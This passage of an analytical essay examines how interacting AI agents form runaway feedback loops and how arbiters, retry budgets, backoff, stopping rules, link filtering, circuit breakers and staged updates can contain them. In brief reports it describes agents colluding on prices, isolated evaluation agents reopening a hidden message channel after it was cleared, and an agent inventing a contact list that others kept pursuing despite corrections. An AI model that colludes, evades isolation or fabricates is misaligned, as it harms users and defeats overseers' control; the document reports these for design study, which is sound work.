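| Regime | Swing in protected quota (blocks) | Swing in capacity limit (blocks) | Latency violations, protected service | Throughput violations, second service |
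|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Service agent alone | 19.0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 10.4 | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

With both agents running, AURA cut the swings in the capacity limit from 8.4 blocks to 0.4 and throughput violations on the second service from 40.2% to 0.3%. However, latency violations on the protected service were higher under AURA than in any other regime.

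The simulated radio was so noisy that the protected service usually missed its target even with fixed settings, so the absolute violation rate means little, but the increase is harder to dismiss. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang removed the agents and fixed the settings at the values where AURA had settled, violations fell to 87.0%. They suspect that AURA's continuing small adjustments caused the remaining six points, but with five runs per regime the gap could be partly chance.

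### Did the dwell time do the work?

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute the swings to stale data. Each agent keeps stepping in the same direction until it sees the effect of its earlier steps, and a dwell time longer than the loop delay should prevent this. But only 11 (2%) of the 548 proposals that AURA rejected failed the dwell check, while the other 537 failed the feasibility check. The deadband never blocked a proposal because the agents always moved in steps of two blocks, which exceeded the one-block threshold.

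Feasibility alone could keep the agents from changing their settings. Under AURA, the quotas settled at about 26 and 18 blocks and the capacity limit at 44. Because the quotas added up to the limit, the service agent had no room to raise a quota and the energy agent had no room to lower the limit.

The dwell time may have mattered more than the counts suggest. One early rejection might have prevented a long series of swings, and AURA may have counted proposals that failed two checks only as feasibility rejections. The experiment shows that the three checks together steadied the network, but it doesn't show that the dwell time contributed much. Running the arbiter with one check at a time would show how much each one does alone.

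The paper's equations also point towards feasibility. When the energy agent lowers the capacity limit, the service agent seeks a larger quota to protect latency. When the quota grows, more capacity looks idle, so the energy agent seeks a lower limit. Each agent responds in the opposite direction to the other's change, so both response strengths are negative. Their product is therefore positive, which makes the loop reinforcing even though the agents have opposing aims.

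Waiting only slows such a loop. Weaker coupling would stop it, and a bound such as AURA's feasibility check limits how far it can grow.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that without an arbiter the agents must eventually cycle, because their resting point is unstable and the quotas cannot grow without limit. The capped reinforcing loop in the two-agent model meets both conditions, yet it settles at its bound. The paper's formula also predicts swings of at least four blocks. During the second rise in demand, the capacity limit moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the predicted minimum.

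Some of that movement may have been the energy agent's ordinary response to changing demand. None of the four regimes ran the energy agent alone, so the results cannot separate its own behaviour from the effect of the interaction. The harm to the second service did not require two agents, since throughput violations were most common when the service agent ran alone.

AURA's better-supported result is that the limit can be placed at the shared resource, where a small program kept two agents from crowding out the second service without inspecting either agent. Fixed settings protected that service almost as well, though AURA also released some capacity as its limit fell from 48 blocks and settled at 44.

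### A flood from similar agents

Rate limits can also protect a shared resource from too many requests. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or one for every 20,500 requests.

Anthropic attributes the flood to conformity. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a tactic that would be a nuisance from one agent causes a collapse when all of them adopt it. The agents were competing for free slots, and asking more often than a rival improves an agent's chance of getting one. This may have created a feedback loop in which each agent sped up because the others had. But similar agents could also have independently chosen 30 requests a second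 from the start, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

A limit of one request per second per program would have cut the total to about 80,000, still nearly 700 for each accepted job. It would also have given agents a reason to start more programs, so the limit would have to apply to each owner. As with the retailers who inflate their orders in a shortage, the better remedy is to remove the advantage of making extra requests. A queue can do this by recording each job once and notifying the agent when its turn comes.

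Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols. Whether agents would follow those protocols depends on their instructions and on how cooperative the model is, whereas a limit that the queue enforces also works on uncooperative agents.

### Retry storms

The job-queue agents chose to send requests constantly, but well-behaved programs can produce a similar flood after a fault, because most of them retry when a request fails or takes too long. If a service is overloaded, the retries add to the overload and cause more failures, which lead to more retries. Engineers call this loop a retry storm.

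It is a common reason that a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. Brooker (2021) objected that people in control engineering and operations research already knew such problems well, which is a reason to expect remedies from those fields to carry over.

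In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) examined 22 of these failures at 11 organisations and found that retries sustained more than half of them. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Metastable failures are still rare. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, reports that the usual safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of failures.

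Huang and colleagues illustrate the loop with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Other work on the same machines temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the capacity returns to 1,000, the load is still 1,400, so the service remains overloaded.

If the capacity had fallen only to 800, nothing would have happened, because the service could still have handled all 700 requests. The linear model has no such threshold. Only large disturbances sustain themselves in this loop, so a test with small ones would wrongly suggest that the system is safe.

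Limiting the number of retries helps by limiting how far they can multiply the work. Let w be the largest possible multiple. Ignoring other effects that reduce capacity, the system always recovers once the trigger is gone if

normal load < normal capacity ÷ w

If clients retry each request at most twice, a request can cause three attempts, so w = 3 and the service must run below a third of its capacity to be sure of recovering. If clients can retry forever, no load is safe. Few operators would leave two thirds of their machines idle, so most accept some risk.

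Huang and colleagues reproduced a retry storm in a database with three copies of its data. Clients sent about 6,200 successful requests a second, waited three seconds for each reply, and retried up to four times. The researchers then took away most of the main server's processing power for a few seconds.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | Recovered |
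| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 a second | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 a second | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | Never recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90%, and the database had still not recovered when the run ended several minutes later. One extra second of disturbance was enough to cause the failure. The limit of four retries was in force throughout but was too loose to prevent it.

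In a separate experiment with a website and its database, raising the clients' timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable. However, a client with a longer timeout takes longer to notice a request that has actually failed.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that limiting the number of retries does not eliminate retry storms. In their simulation, clients sent 30 requests per step to a server that could handle 35, so retrying every request once would have overloaded it. Making clients wait longer after each failure eliminated the storm but increased delays. Serving new requests before retries also eliminated it, without the extra delay. In the original design, the server wasted capacity on retries of requests it had already answered.

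### Retry budgets

Retries multiply when each program in a chain makes its own. *How Uber Protects Against Retry Storms* (2026), by engineers at the ride-hailing company, describes a chain in which every service retries a failed request once. If the fault is three links down the chain, the failing service receives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times its normal load. A failing database would receive the same multiple if a planning agent, its sub-agent and the tool that queries the database each retried once.

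A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of normal traffic. If each service in the chain may add at most 10%, the load on the failing service is at most 1.1³ = 1.33 times normal. In the example from Huang and colleagues, a 10% budget would have kept the load at 770 requests a second, and the service would have recovered as soon as its capacity returned.

Retry budgets limit retries only lightly when faults are rare and heavily when they are common, which suits a reinforcing loop. If 1% of requests fail, every failed request can be retried, but if all requests fail, only one in ten can. The rest are lost for the moment, though most of them would have failed again anyway.

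According to Uber, retry budgets are not enough because engineers must set them by hand for each service, and no service has information about how retries multiply across the chain. Uber's engineers therefore built a system that identifies where an error began and lets only the service that directly called the failing one retry. With the same budget, this lowers the load on the failing service from 1.33 times normal to 1.1 times.

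### Backoff, jitter and acting in step

Exponential backoff makes a program double its wait after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, then 4, then 8. This lowers the rate of retries while a service is failing, but programs that failed at the same time will keep retrying at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 agents simultaneously lose their connection to a service that can accept 100 a second and refuses the rest. Each agent retries after one second and doubles its wait after every refusal. All 1,000 therefore return after one second, the remaining 900 two seconds later, and the remaining 800 four seconds after that. The last hundred connect after 1,023 seconds (about 17 minutes), although the service could have accepted all 1,000 in ten seconds.

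Jitter is a random variation in the wait. If each of the 1,000 agents instead picks a random moment in the next 16 seconds, about 63 arrive each second, and nearly all connect on the first attempt. Programs usually combine the two methods by doubling the range they pick from.

During a Google cloud outage in June 2025, restarting tasks in one system overloaded a database table they all accessed, because they had no randomised exponential backoff, according to Google's incident report, which the ticketing-software company Ventrata reproduced on its status page. In one large region, full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, as Google limited how quickly new tasks could start.

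Rate limits can create the same kind of crowd. If every agent's hourly quota resets on the hour, agents that have used up their quotas by 10:40 all wait until 11:00 and then act together. This is bad timing for the eleven agents competing for charging slots, because their disturbances grow only when they move together. Starting each agent's hour at a different random time avoids this simultaneous restart.

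### The Exchange Online outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed in a way that showed how waiting programs can obstruct a recovery. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden software defect that appeared under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved onto the same gateway servers, and North American use was at its peak. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, which then became more likely to fail. More than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding.

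Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) measured the traffic from outside. Connection attempts rose as much as 68% above the expected level as email programs and phones kept retrying, while responses fell about 73% below it. The waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed the servers that Microsoft brought back, and they failed again. Attempts jumped again when the lasting recovery began, because many programs reconnected at the same time. Microsoft applied its fix to large groups of servers at a time, sometimes more than half of a region.

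Infoblox says traffic was disrupted for nearly 18 hours. According to the times from Microsoft's final report, given in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the impact lasted almost 24 hours, some of it partial or intermittent.

Retries were probably not the main source of the overload. With 80% of servers gone, normal traffic alone, spread evenly, would put five times the usual load on each remaining server. A 68% rise in attempts would bring that to 8.4 times. Better backoff would have eased the recovery but not prevented the initial collapse, in which the redistribution of traffic formed its own reinforcing loop.

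The retrying programs also ran on millions of users' devices, where Microsoft could not quickly change their timing. An operator in that position has to limit connections itself, accepting only as many as its working servers can handle. The same would apply to a company whose service other people's AI agents depend on.

### Stopping rules for agents that keep answering each other

A rate limit slows an exchange of messages without ending it. Two agents limited to one message an hour each can still reply to each other for months. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, calls this a reactive loop, in which one agent writes a finding, another writes a follow-up, and the first responds to that. The agents use up computing time without getting closer to a result. The guide recommends deciding in advance when the work will stop.

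The simplest rule is a maximum number of rounds. In the loop with a gain of 2.25, a limit of three rounds lets a disturbance grow to 11 times its size, and a limit of five lets it grow to 58 times. A limit on rounds thus limits growth, provided the gain is not extreme. Rounds have to be counted per task, because otherwise the agents can reset the count by starting a new conversation.

The system's behavior when it reaches the limit matters as much as the limit's value. Anthropic describes a drafting agent and a checking agent that can go back and forth indefinitely if the drafter cannot satisfy the checker. It suggests handing the problem to a person or returning the best attempt with a warning. The best attempt may come well before the last. In the opposing loop with a gain of −2.25, for example, the original draft was the best version. Choosing the best attempt requires a score for each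 draft that doesn't come from the agents' argument.

A time budget works like a limit on rounds, and would have ended the nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos*. But fast agents can do a lot of damage within a long time budget, so time budgets suit slow work better.

Another rule stops the agents after several rounds in a row without new findings. This is close to a deadband, since it treats small changes as no change. The rule lets productive work continue and ends an exchange that has settled, but it will not end one that is growing or cycling between two answers. It may also fail to stop agents that keep rewording old points, because these can look like new findings. A fixed limit on rounds or time is therefore still necessary.

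Anthropic's remaining suggestion is to appoint one agent to decide when the answer is good enough. This agent can recognise when an argument is no longer making progress, which a simple counter cannot. But if it also contributes to the discussion, it becomes part of the loop it is meant to end. In the committees that Shimao and colleagues studied, the chair who synthesised the discussion was the most likely amplifier. It would be safer for the appointed agent to read the exchange and stop it without adding anything the others will answer.

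## Cutting, weakening or filtering links

One way to decouple agents is to remove links between them. For example, if an agent can read a discussion but not add to it, its mistakes cannot spread to the others through the discussion and then feed back to it. Designers can also weaken a link, filter what passes along it, or cut it temporarily when a trigger fires, as a circuit breaker does.

| Form | What the link carries | Example with the writer and the editor |
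|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing | The writer never sees the editor's requests |
| Weakening | A fraction of every influence | The software passes on 40% of each requested change |
| Filtering | Some content in full and none of the rest | Requests about facts get through, but requests about length do not |
| Circuit breaker | Everything until a trigger fires, then nothing for a time | Requests stop for a day once a draft is 500 words off target |

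### Weakening a link in the two-agent model

Damping and rate limits slow the growth of the reinforcing loop, and a cap bounds it, but small disturbances still grow. Weakening a link lowers the gain itself. If the software passes on a fraction w of each change the editor requests, the writer's rule becomes x_next = w·a·y and the gain becomes w·a·b, or 2.25·w, which is below 1 when w is below 1/2.25, or about 0.44. If the designer scales both links by the same factor, it only has to be below about 0.67, because it applies twice on each trip around the loop. Weakening suits an operator who controls the channel but neither agent.

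A gain just below 1 lets temporary disturbances die out, but it still magnifies lasting ones. Suppose the publisher asks the writer for 100 extra words in every draft, which adds 1 to x at each step. The draft then settles 1/(1 − 2.25·w) units above its old length.

| w | Loop gain | Passing disturbance of 1 after five trips | Final effect of a lasting push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 57.7 | Grows without end |
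| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.8 | Grows without end |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At w = 0.4, the publisher's request for 100 extra words ends up adding 1,000. A designer should therefore aim well below the threshold.

The same limit of 0.44 on w stabilises the opposing loop, but in that loop the link is also useful. With w = 0.4 the gain is −0.9, and the editor's objections reduce the lasting push from 1 unit to 0.53. Removing the link would leave the whole push in place.

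Software can multiply a number by 0.4, but it can't do that to a paragraph. Dropping 60% of messages at random also lowers the average gain to 0.9, but each disturbance then returns either at full strength or not at all. About one in a hundred survives five trips around the loop, and by then it is 58 times its original size. Another way to weaken links made of text is to shorten the agents' memory, which slowed the growth of differences in Shimao and colleagues' committees.

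### What agents lose when links go

The value of a link depends on whether the agents need each other's information. Agents can easily divide the work of finding security flaws. In Anthropic's test, independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, while 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 using 27 million. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

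About half of the 266 flaws lay outside the core code that the independent agents had to search, so these totals overstate the forum's advantage. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The communicating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. For a task like this, removing links seems to reduce the number of flaws found per token only slightly, if at all, and running both kinds of team finds more than running either alone. The comparison doesn't show how much the forum itself helped, because the communicating agents also chose where to look.

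Links can help much more when agents work on the same problem with little data. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model each tried to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could test a function at only eight points, so five copies could pool up to 40 results. An agent that always guessed the average would score 0.5, and a perfect score was 1. Access to a shared message board raised the score of Google's Argon 4 from 0.629 to 0.943. Two OpenAI models gained about 0.11 and 0.10, while the other ten models gained little or nothing. Several of those ten posted messages without benefiting from them, so the loss from cutting a link also depends on how well the agents use it.

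Agents sometimes cut links themselves by avoiding each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game in a common codebase. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents 980, but the changes often conflicted and few were merged into the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because the typical agent hardly touched files that others were working on. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged changes at a high rate while also working substantially on shared files. All the games were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether avoiding each other's files made them worse. It suggests that an operator who counts only conflicts could mistake a group that has stopped collaborating for one that collaborates well.

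Decisions are hardest to make without links when the relevant facts are spread across agents. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, and individual agents held the facts that would have corrected it. After a discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%.

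Being able to talk freely was not enough to make these groups use what their members knew. But without links, each agent would have had to decide mainly on the misleading facts they all shared. Anthropic attributes the failures to discussions that converge on what everyone already knows, in which agents either don't share their own facts or don't press them when the group seems to agree.

### How false claims spread through different layouts

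Removing a link blocks errors and useful facts alike. Xie and colleagues tried to separate the two with a filter, and used their model of how agents adopt a false claim to decide what the filter should change. The spreading condition β·ρ(A) > δ is an approximation for the early rounds, when few agents rely on the claim. The full rule for agent i is

s_i,next = (1 − δ)·s_i + (1 − s_i)·[1 − Π(1 − β·s_j)]

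where Π multiplies together one bracket for each agent j that agent i reads. Each bracket is the probability that agent j fails to pass on the claim in this round, so the product is the probability that they all fail. The factor 1 − s_i appears because only an agent that doesn't yet rely on the claim can adopt it. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads one affected agent has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in a round, while an agent that reads four has an 84% chance.

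To fit the model, the researchers gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each layout.

| Layout | Who reads whom | β | δ | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | A central agent and four others read each other | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
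| Mesh | Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The codeword spread about equally fast in the star, which has 8 one-way links, and the mesh, which has 20. The spectral radius ρ(A) is 2 for the star and 4 for the mesh, but β·ρ(A) is 1.34 and 1.48 respectively, because each link in the star passed on the codeword more often. This nearly cancelled the benefit of having fewer links, so a designer who removes links can't assume that the remaining ones will behave as before. The codeword carried no meaning, so these values measure how readily agents copy text and may differ for claims that an agent could check.

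In a star network, how far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. When Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice with the central agent, it spread to the whole group in both systems they tested. When they planted it with an outer agent, it reached 9.7% of the group in one system and 15.9% in the other. A filter is therefore most useful on the links out of the central agent.

### A filter that traces claims to their origin

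Xie and colleagues built a filter that intercepts messages but leaves every link in place. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims, which also stores each claim's source and the claims it depends on. A claim that follows from the record goes through. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a correction. After a set number of failed attempts, the filter drops the claim and sends the rest of the message, so the exchange can't continue forever.

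New claims, which the record neither supports nor contradicts, are harder to handle. The filter's light mode passes them on with a warning. The balanced mode uses outside evidence to check new claims from influential agents, such as the agent at the centre of a star network, and the strict mode checks all new claims this way.

The researchers tested the filter by planting one false claim in each run and looking for it in the final result. They compared it with three alternatives: agents reviewing their own messages, software that replaces whole messages it judges unsafe, and software that checks only whether one agent is allowed to hand over to another. The table shows averages over three agent systems and three wordings of the claim.

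| Method | Final result free of the planted error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim filter, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Whole-message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
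| Handover checks | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The strict mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens as the light mode and prevents the error in another 5% of runs. Both modes did worse than their averages with some wordings. In one of the three systems, the light mode kept out the error only 58% of the time with one wording, and the strict mode only 77% with another.

The filter has little effect if it can't block. When Xie and colleagues kept its checks but turned off blocking, only about 3% of results were free of the error, compared with 2% with no protection. The checks still used nearly 35,000 tokens.

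The researchers also fitted their spreading model to runs with and without the filter. In a star of four agents, the light mode reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents affected at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ also fell, from 0.08 to 0, so the claim would still grow by about 12% per round at first. In a mesh of four agents, initial growth was about 15% per round, even in strict mode. If these values are right, the filter slows the spread without stopping it, and a longer conversation could still end with most agents relying on the claim. This is uncertain because a short run in which few agents adopt a claim reveals little about how quickly they drop it.

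### Does filtering remove correct information?

Xie and colleagues did not count how many correct claims the filter blocked. The closest evidence is the share of usable results, which is almost as high as the share free of the planted error, so the filter seldom removed so much that the work failed. The whole-message filter did much worse on this measure, probably because it discarded the correct parts of a message along with the false one.

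The small language model that compared claims with the record classified only 71% of a set of human-labelled claims correctly, and 80% of the claims it marked as supported were. The strict and balanced modes also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. In a field without a trusted reference, more claims would remain uncertain, and the operator would have to choose between passing them on and discarding them.

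Anthropic's scattered-facts task suggests that the correct claims most at risk are decisive facts known to only one agent. They look much like inventions because no other agent has confirmed them. The light mode would let such a fact through with a warning, but agents that already defer to a consensus might then give it even less weight. Nobody has yet tested the filter on this kind of task.

Judging the source instead of the claim has a similar drawback. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose between options using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 kept getting about 85% of its routing decisions right, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making the weaker models more sceptical of everyone might protect them here, but Anthropic warns that it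 would make them worse at listening to a lone agent with a decisive fact.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts a link only when there is trouble. Suppose both agents in the reinforcing loop use damping with s = 0.3, so their shared deviation grows by 15% per step. A breaker cuts both links for five steps whenever the deviation reaches 10 units. During the cut, each agent drifts back towards its resting point, and the deviation falls to 1.7. Once the links return, the deviation takes about 13 steps to reach 10 again. The breaker then cuts the links again and the cycle repeats, so the deviation stays bounded but the loop never settles.

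If the agents instead hold their positions during the cut, the deviation is still 10 when the links return, and the breaker trips again immediately. A pause helps only if something corrects the deviation before the links return.

Stock exchanges halt continuous trading when a price or an index moves too far, to give investors time to reassess. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index stops the whole market for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. European halts have mostly applied to single shares. They often end with an auction, which collects orders for a while and then sets the price at which the most shares can be traded.

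*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the European Union's markets regulator, examined 8,896 trading halts between April and December 2016. Prices were significantly less volatile after a halt than before it, but trading became more expensive because the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Some of the fall in volatility would probably have happened anyway, since halts begin when prices are unusually volatile.

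Trading halts should work best when the price has moved for no good reason. If a share falls because the company has lost money, a halt only delays the fall. Operators of AI agents face the same problem, because a circuit breaker triggered by the size of a change can be tripped by a runaway loop or by agents responding correctly to real news.

### Do traders rush to act before a halt?

Traders who fear being unable to sell when a circuit breaker halts trading have a reason to sell before the halt. Their sales push the price closer to the trigger, which gives others more reason to sell early. Economists call this the magnet effect, and if it is strong, a circuit breaker can cause the crash it is meant to prevent.

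The best-known example is a rule China introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market for the day on 4 January, its first day in force, and again on 7 January, half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would shut traders out for the day, which may have given them an unusually strong incentive to sell. But the market was already under stress, so prices might have fallen sharply even without the rule.

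*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Sifat and Mohamad do not think this majority settles the question. Market-wide halts are rare, so most studies concern limits on single shares or futures. Many also use only end-of-day prices, which can't show a rush in the last few minutes before a limit is hit. Researchers seldom know what the price would have done without the limit, and a price that is already falling fast will often keep falling anyway.

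Brogaard and Roshak (2016) did have a good comparison between shares with and without limits, because US regulators introduced the limits for different groups of shares at different times. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, the comparison showed no magnet effect. Informed traders held back as the limit approached, and extreme price movements became rarer and less severe.

Later work has not resolved the disagreement. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to predict that volatility and trading rise sharply as the market nears a halt, and they report data that support this. By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading before the US halts of March 2020. The federation represents the exchanges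 that run the halts, but Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, also found that trading volume fell before most of the halts they studied. A rush to trade before a halt therefore seems possible but far from inevitable.

A designer can make a rush to trade before a halt less likely. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a proposal to randomise halts so that traders can't time their orders around them. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues from theory for a trigger based on volatility instead of price, because the price tends to move towards a fixed trigger level. A designer could also keep the trigger secret, though uncertainty about a halt may scare off traders who would steady the market. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether secrecy helps.

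None of these studies tested how AI agents respond to a circuit breaker. An agent has a reason to rush only if it can foresee the cut and would lose something by it. A writer agent and an editor agent would gain little by hurrying before a breaker stopped their messages. But if a breaker limits access to a scarce resource, such as computing time, agents have a reason to act early, just as retailers have a reason to inflate their orders before a shortage.

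### Links the designer does not know about

Decoupling works only on links the designer has found. Suppose the editor influences the writer through direct requests, with a strength of 0.7, and through a shared style guide that the editor keeps revising, with a strength of 0.8, for a total of a = 1.5. Cutting off the requests leaves a loop gain of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, where 1.5 is the strength of the writer's influence on the editor, so the deviation still grows. The cut would have been enough if the style guide's strength had been below 0.67 and the writer had not started relying on it more once the requests stopped.

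Agents that compete in a market may not need a private channel to coordinate prices. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public list of offers. A market can't function if its prices are hidden, so the operator could at most delay or blur that information.

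Shared storage can link agents even when nobody tells them they share it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and two others unrelated sums. The instructions described a small data store as each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. The agents with half a calculation could get the right answer only by finding each other's results. Both got it in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the test and 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When each agent had a private store that looked identical, they never succeeded.

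The link between agents depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting an answer. GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs with that instruction, but in only 1 without it. Without it, they still checked the workspace at the start but rarely returned after another agent had written to it. Rewording a prompt can therefore create or remove a link by accident, whereas giving agents separate storage removes it regardless of the prompt.

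A shared file can also carry an error. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called AI Village, in which an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real. A filter on messages would have missed the file. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, so that claims can be traced in stored files as well as in messages.

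Agents may also reopen a link that someone has closed. In July 2026, agents that were meant to be isolated in OpenAI evaluations exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that OpenAI once cleared the messages without noticing them, and that the agents later set up the exchange again. Emptying a shared store resembles a circuit breaker because it cuts the link only until someone writes to the store again.

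Agents with similar training can behave alike even when no link connects them. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time on the same project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, without needing to influence one another. Cutting links won't make such agents behave differently from each other, and matching behaviour alone doesn't prove that a link remains. A tester can check for a link by changing what one agent does and seeing whether the others respond.

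Agents can still become linked because they are similar. In one run that Abrahamsson and colleagues describe, the two agents with unrelated sums both stored their answers under the name "eighth_term", and the second answer overwrote the first. The first agent then read the wrong number, though it noticed the mistake. Giving each agent its own set of names prevents such collisions.

Cutting a link can also affect more of the system than the designer intended if other links are unknown. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main exchange for a share halted trading, trading in it dried up on smaller exchanges that were still open, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. Pausing one AI agent could similarly stall every agent that waits for its output, including some the operator doesn't know about.

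## Staged updates: changing who adapts and when

Staged updates control when each agent may change the way it responds, without cutting the links through which agents influence one another. They take three main forms.

| Form | Rule | Example with the writer and the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Only one agent adapts at a time | The editor's guidelines stay fixed while the writer adjusts to them, then the reverse |
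| Different speeds | One agent adapts much more slowly than the other | The writer adjusts after every draft, the editor once a month |
| Partial release | Some copies of an agent receive a new version before the rest | One writer in ten runs the new model |

A rate limit restricts how often an agent acts, while staged updates restrict changes to its strategy or weights. A trading agent limited to one order an hour can still change its strategy before every order. Under staged updates, it could place a thousand orders a minute, as long as it kept choosing them in the same way.

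The schedule has to cover everything that can change an agent's behaviour. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of single-agent systems, distinguishes changes to an agent's model from changes to its tools, which include its memory and skill library. If a developer retrains five agents one at a time while all five keep rewriting their memories, the agents are still adapting simultaneously.

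### Taking turns in the two-agent model

Let x now describe the length the writer habitually aims for, and y the change the editor habitually requests. Both agents use damping, so each moves a fraction s of the way towards its preferred response. This time the editor waits until the writer has moved:

x_next = (1 − s)·x + s·a·y

y_next = (1 − s)·y + s·b·x_next

The editor responds to x_next instead of x, and the method is otherwise the same as simultaneous damping. In the opposing loop, with a gain of −2.25, this change raises the limit on s from about 0.615 to 0.8.

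To see why, consider the borderline case, in which each round reverses both deviations without changing their size. Then x_next = −x and y_next = −y, and the two rules become

−(2 − s)·x = s·a·y

(2 − s)·y = s·b·x

Multiplying the two equations together gives (2 − s)² = −s²·a·b = 2.25·s². So 2 − s = 1.5·s, and s = 2/(1 + 1.5) = 0.8. Deviations shrink for any smaller s. The table shows s = 0.7, which is too large for agents that move together but safe for agents that take turns.

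| Round | x, moving together | y, moving together | x, taking turns | y, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −1.05 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
| 2 | −1.01 | −0.63 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.97 | 0.87 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.28 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.53 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Taking turns helps because the editor no longer reacts to an out-of-date position. The agents also settle much faster. When they move together, they can shrink a deviation by at most 17% per step. With turns and s = 0.7, it shrinks by 70% per round, which is faster even if a round takes twice as long as a step. Some damping is still necessary, because at s = 1 the deviation grows by a factor of 2.25 each round, just as it does without turns.

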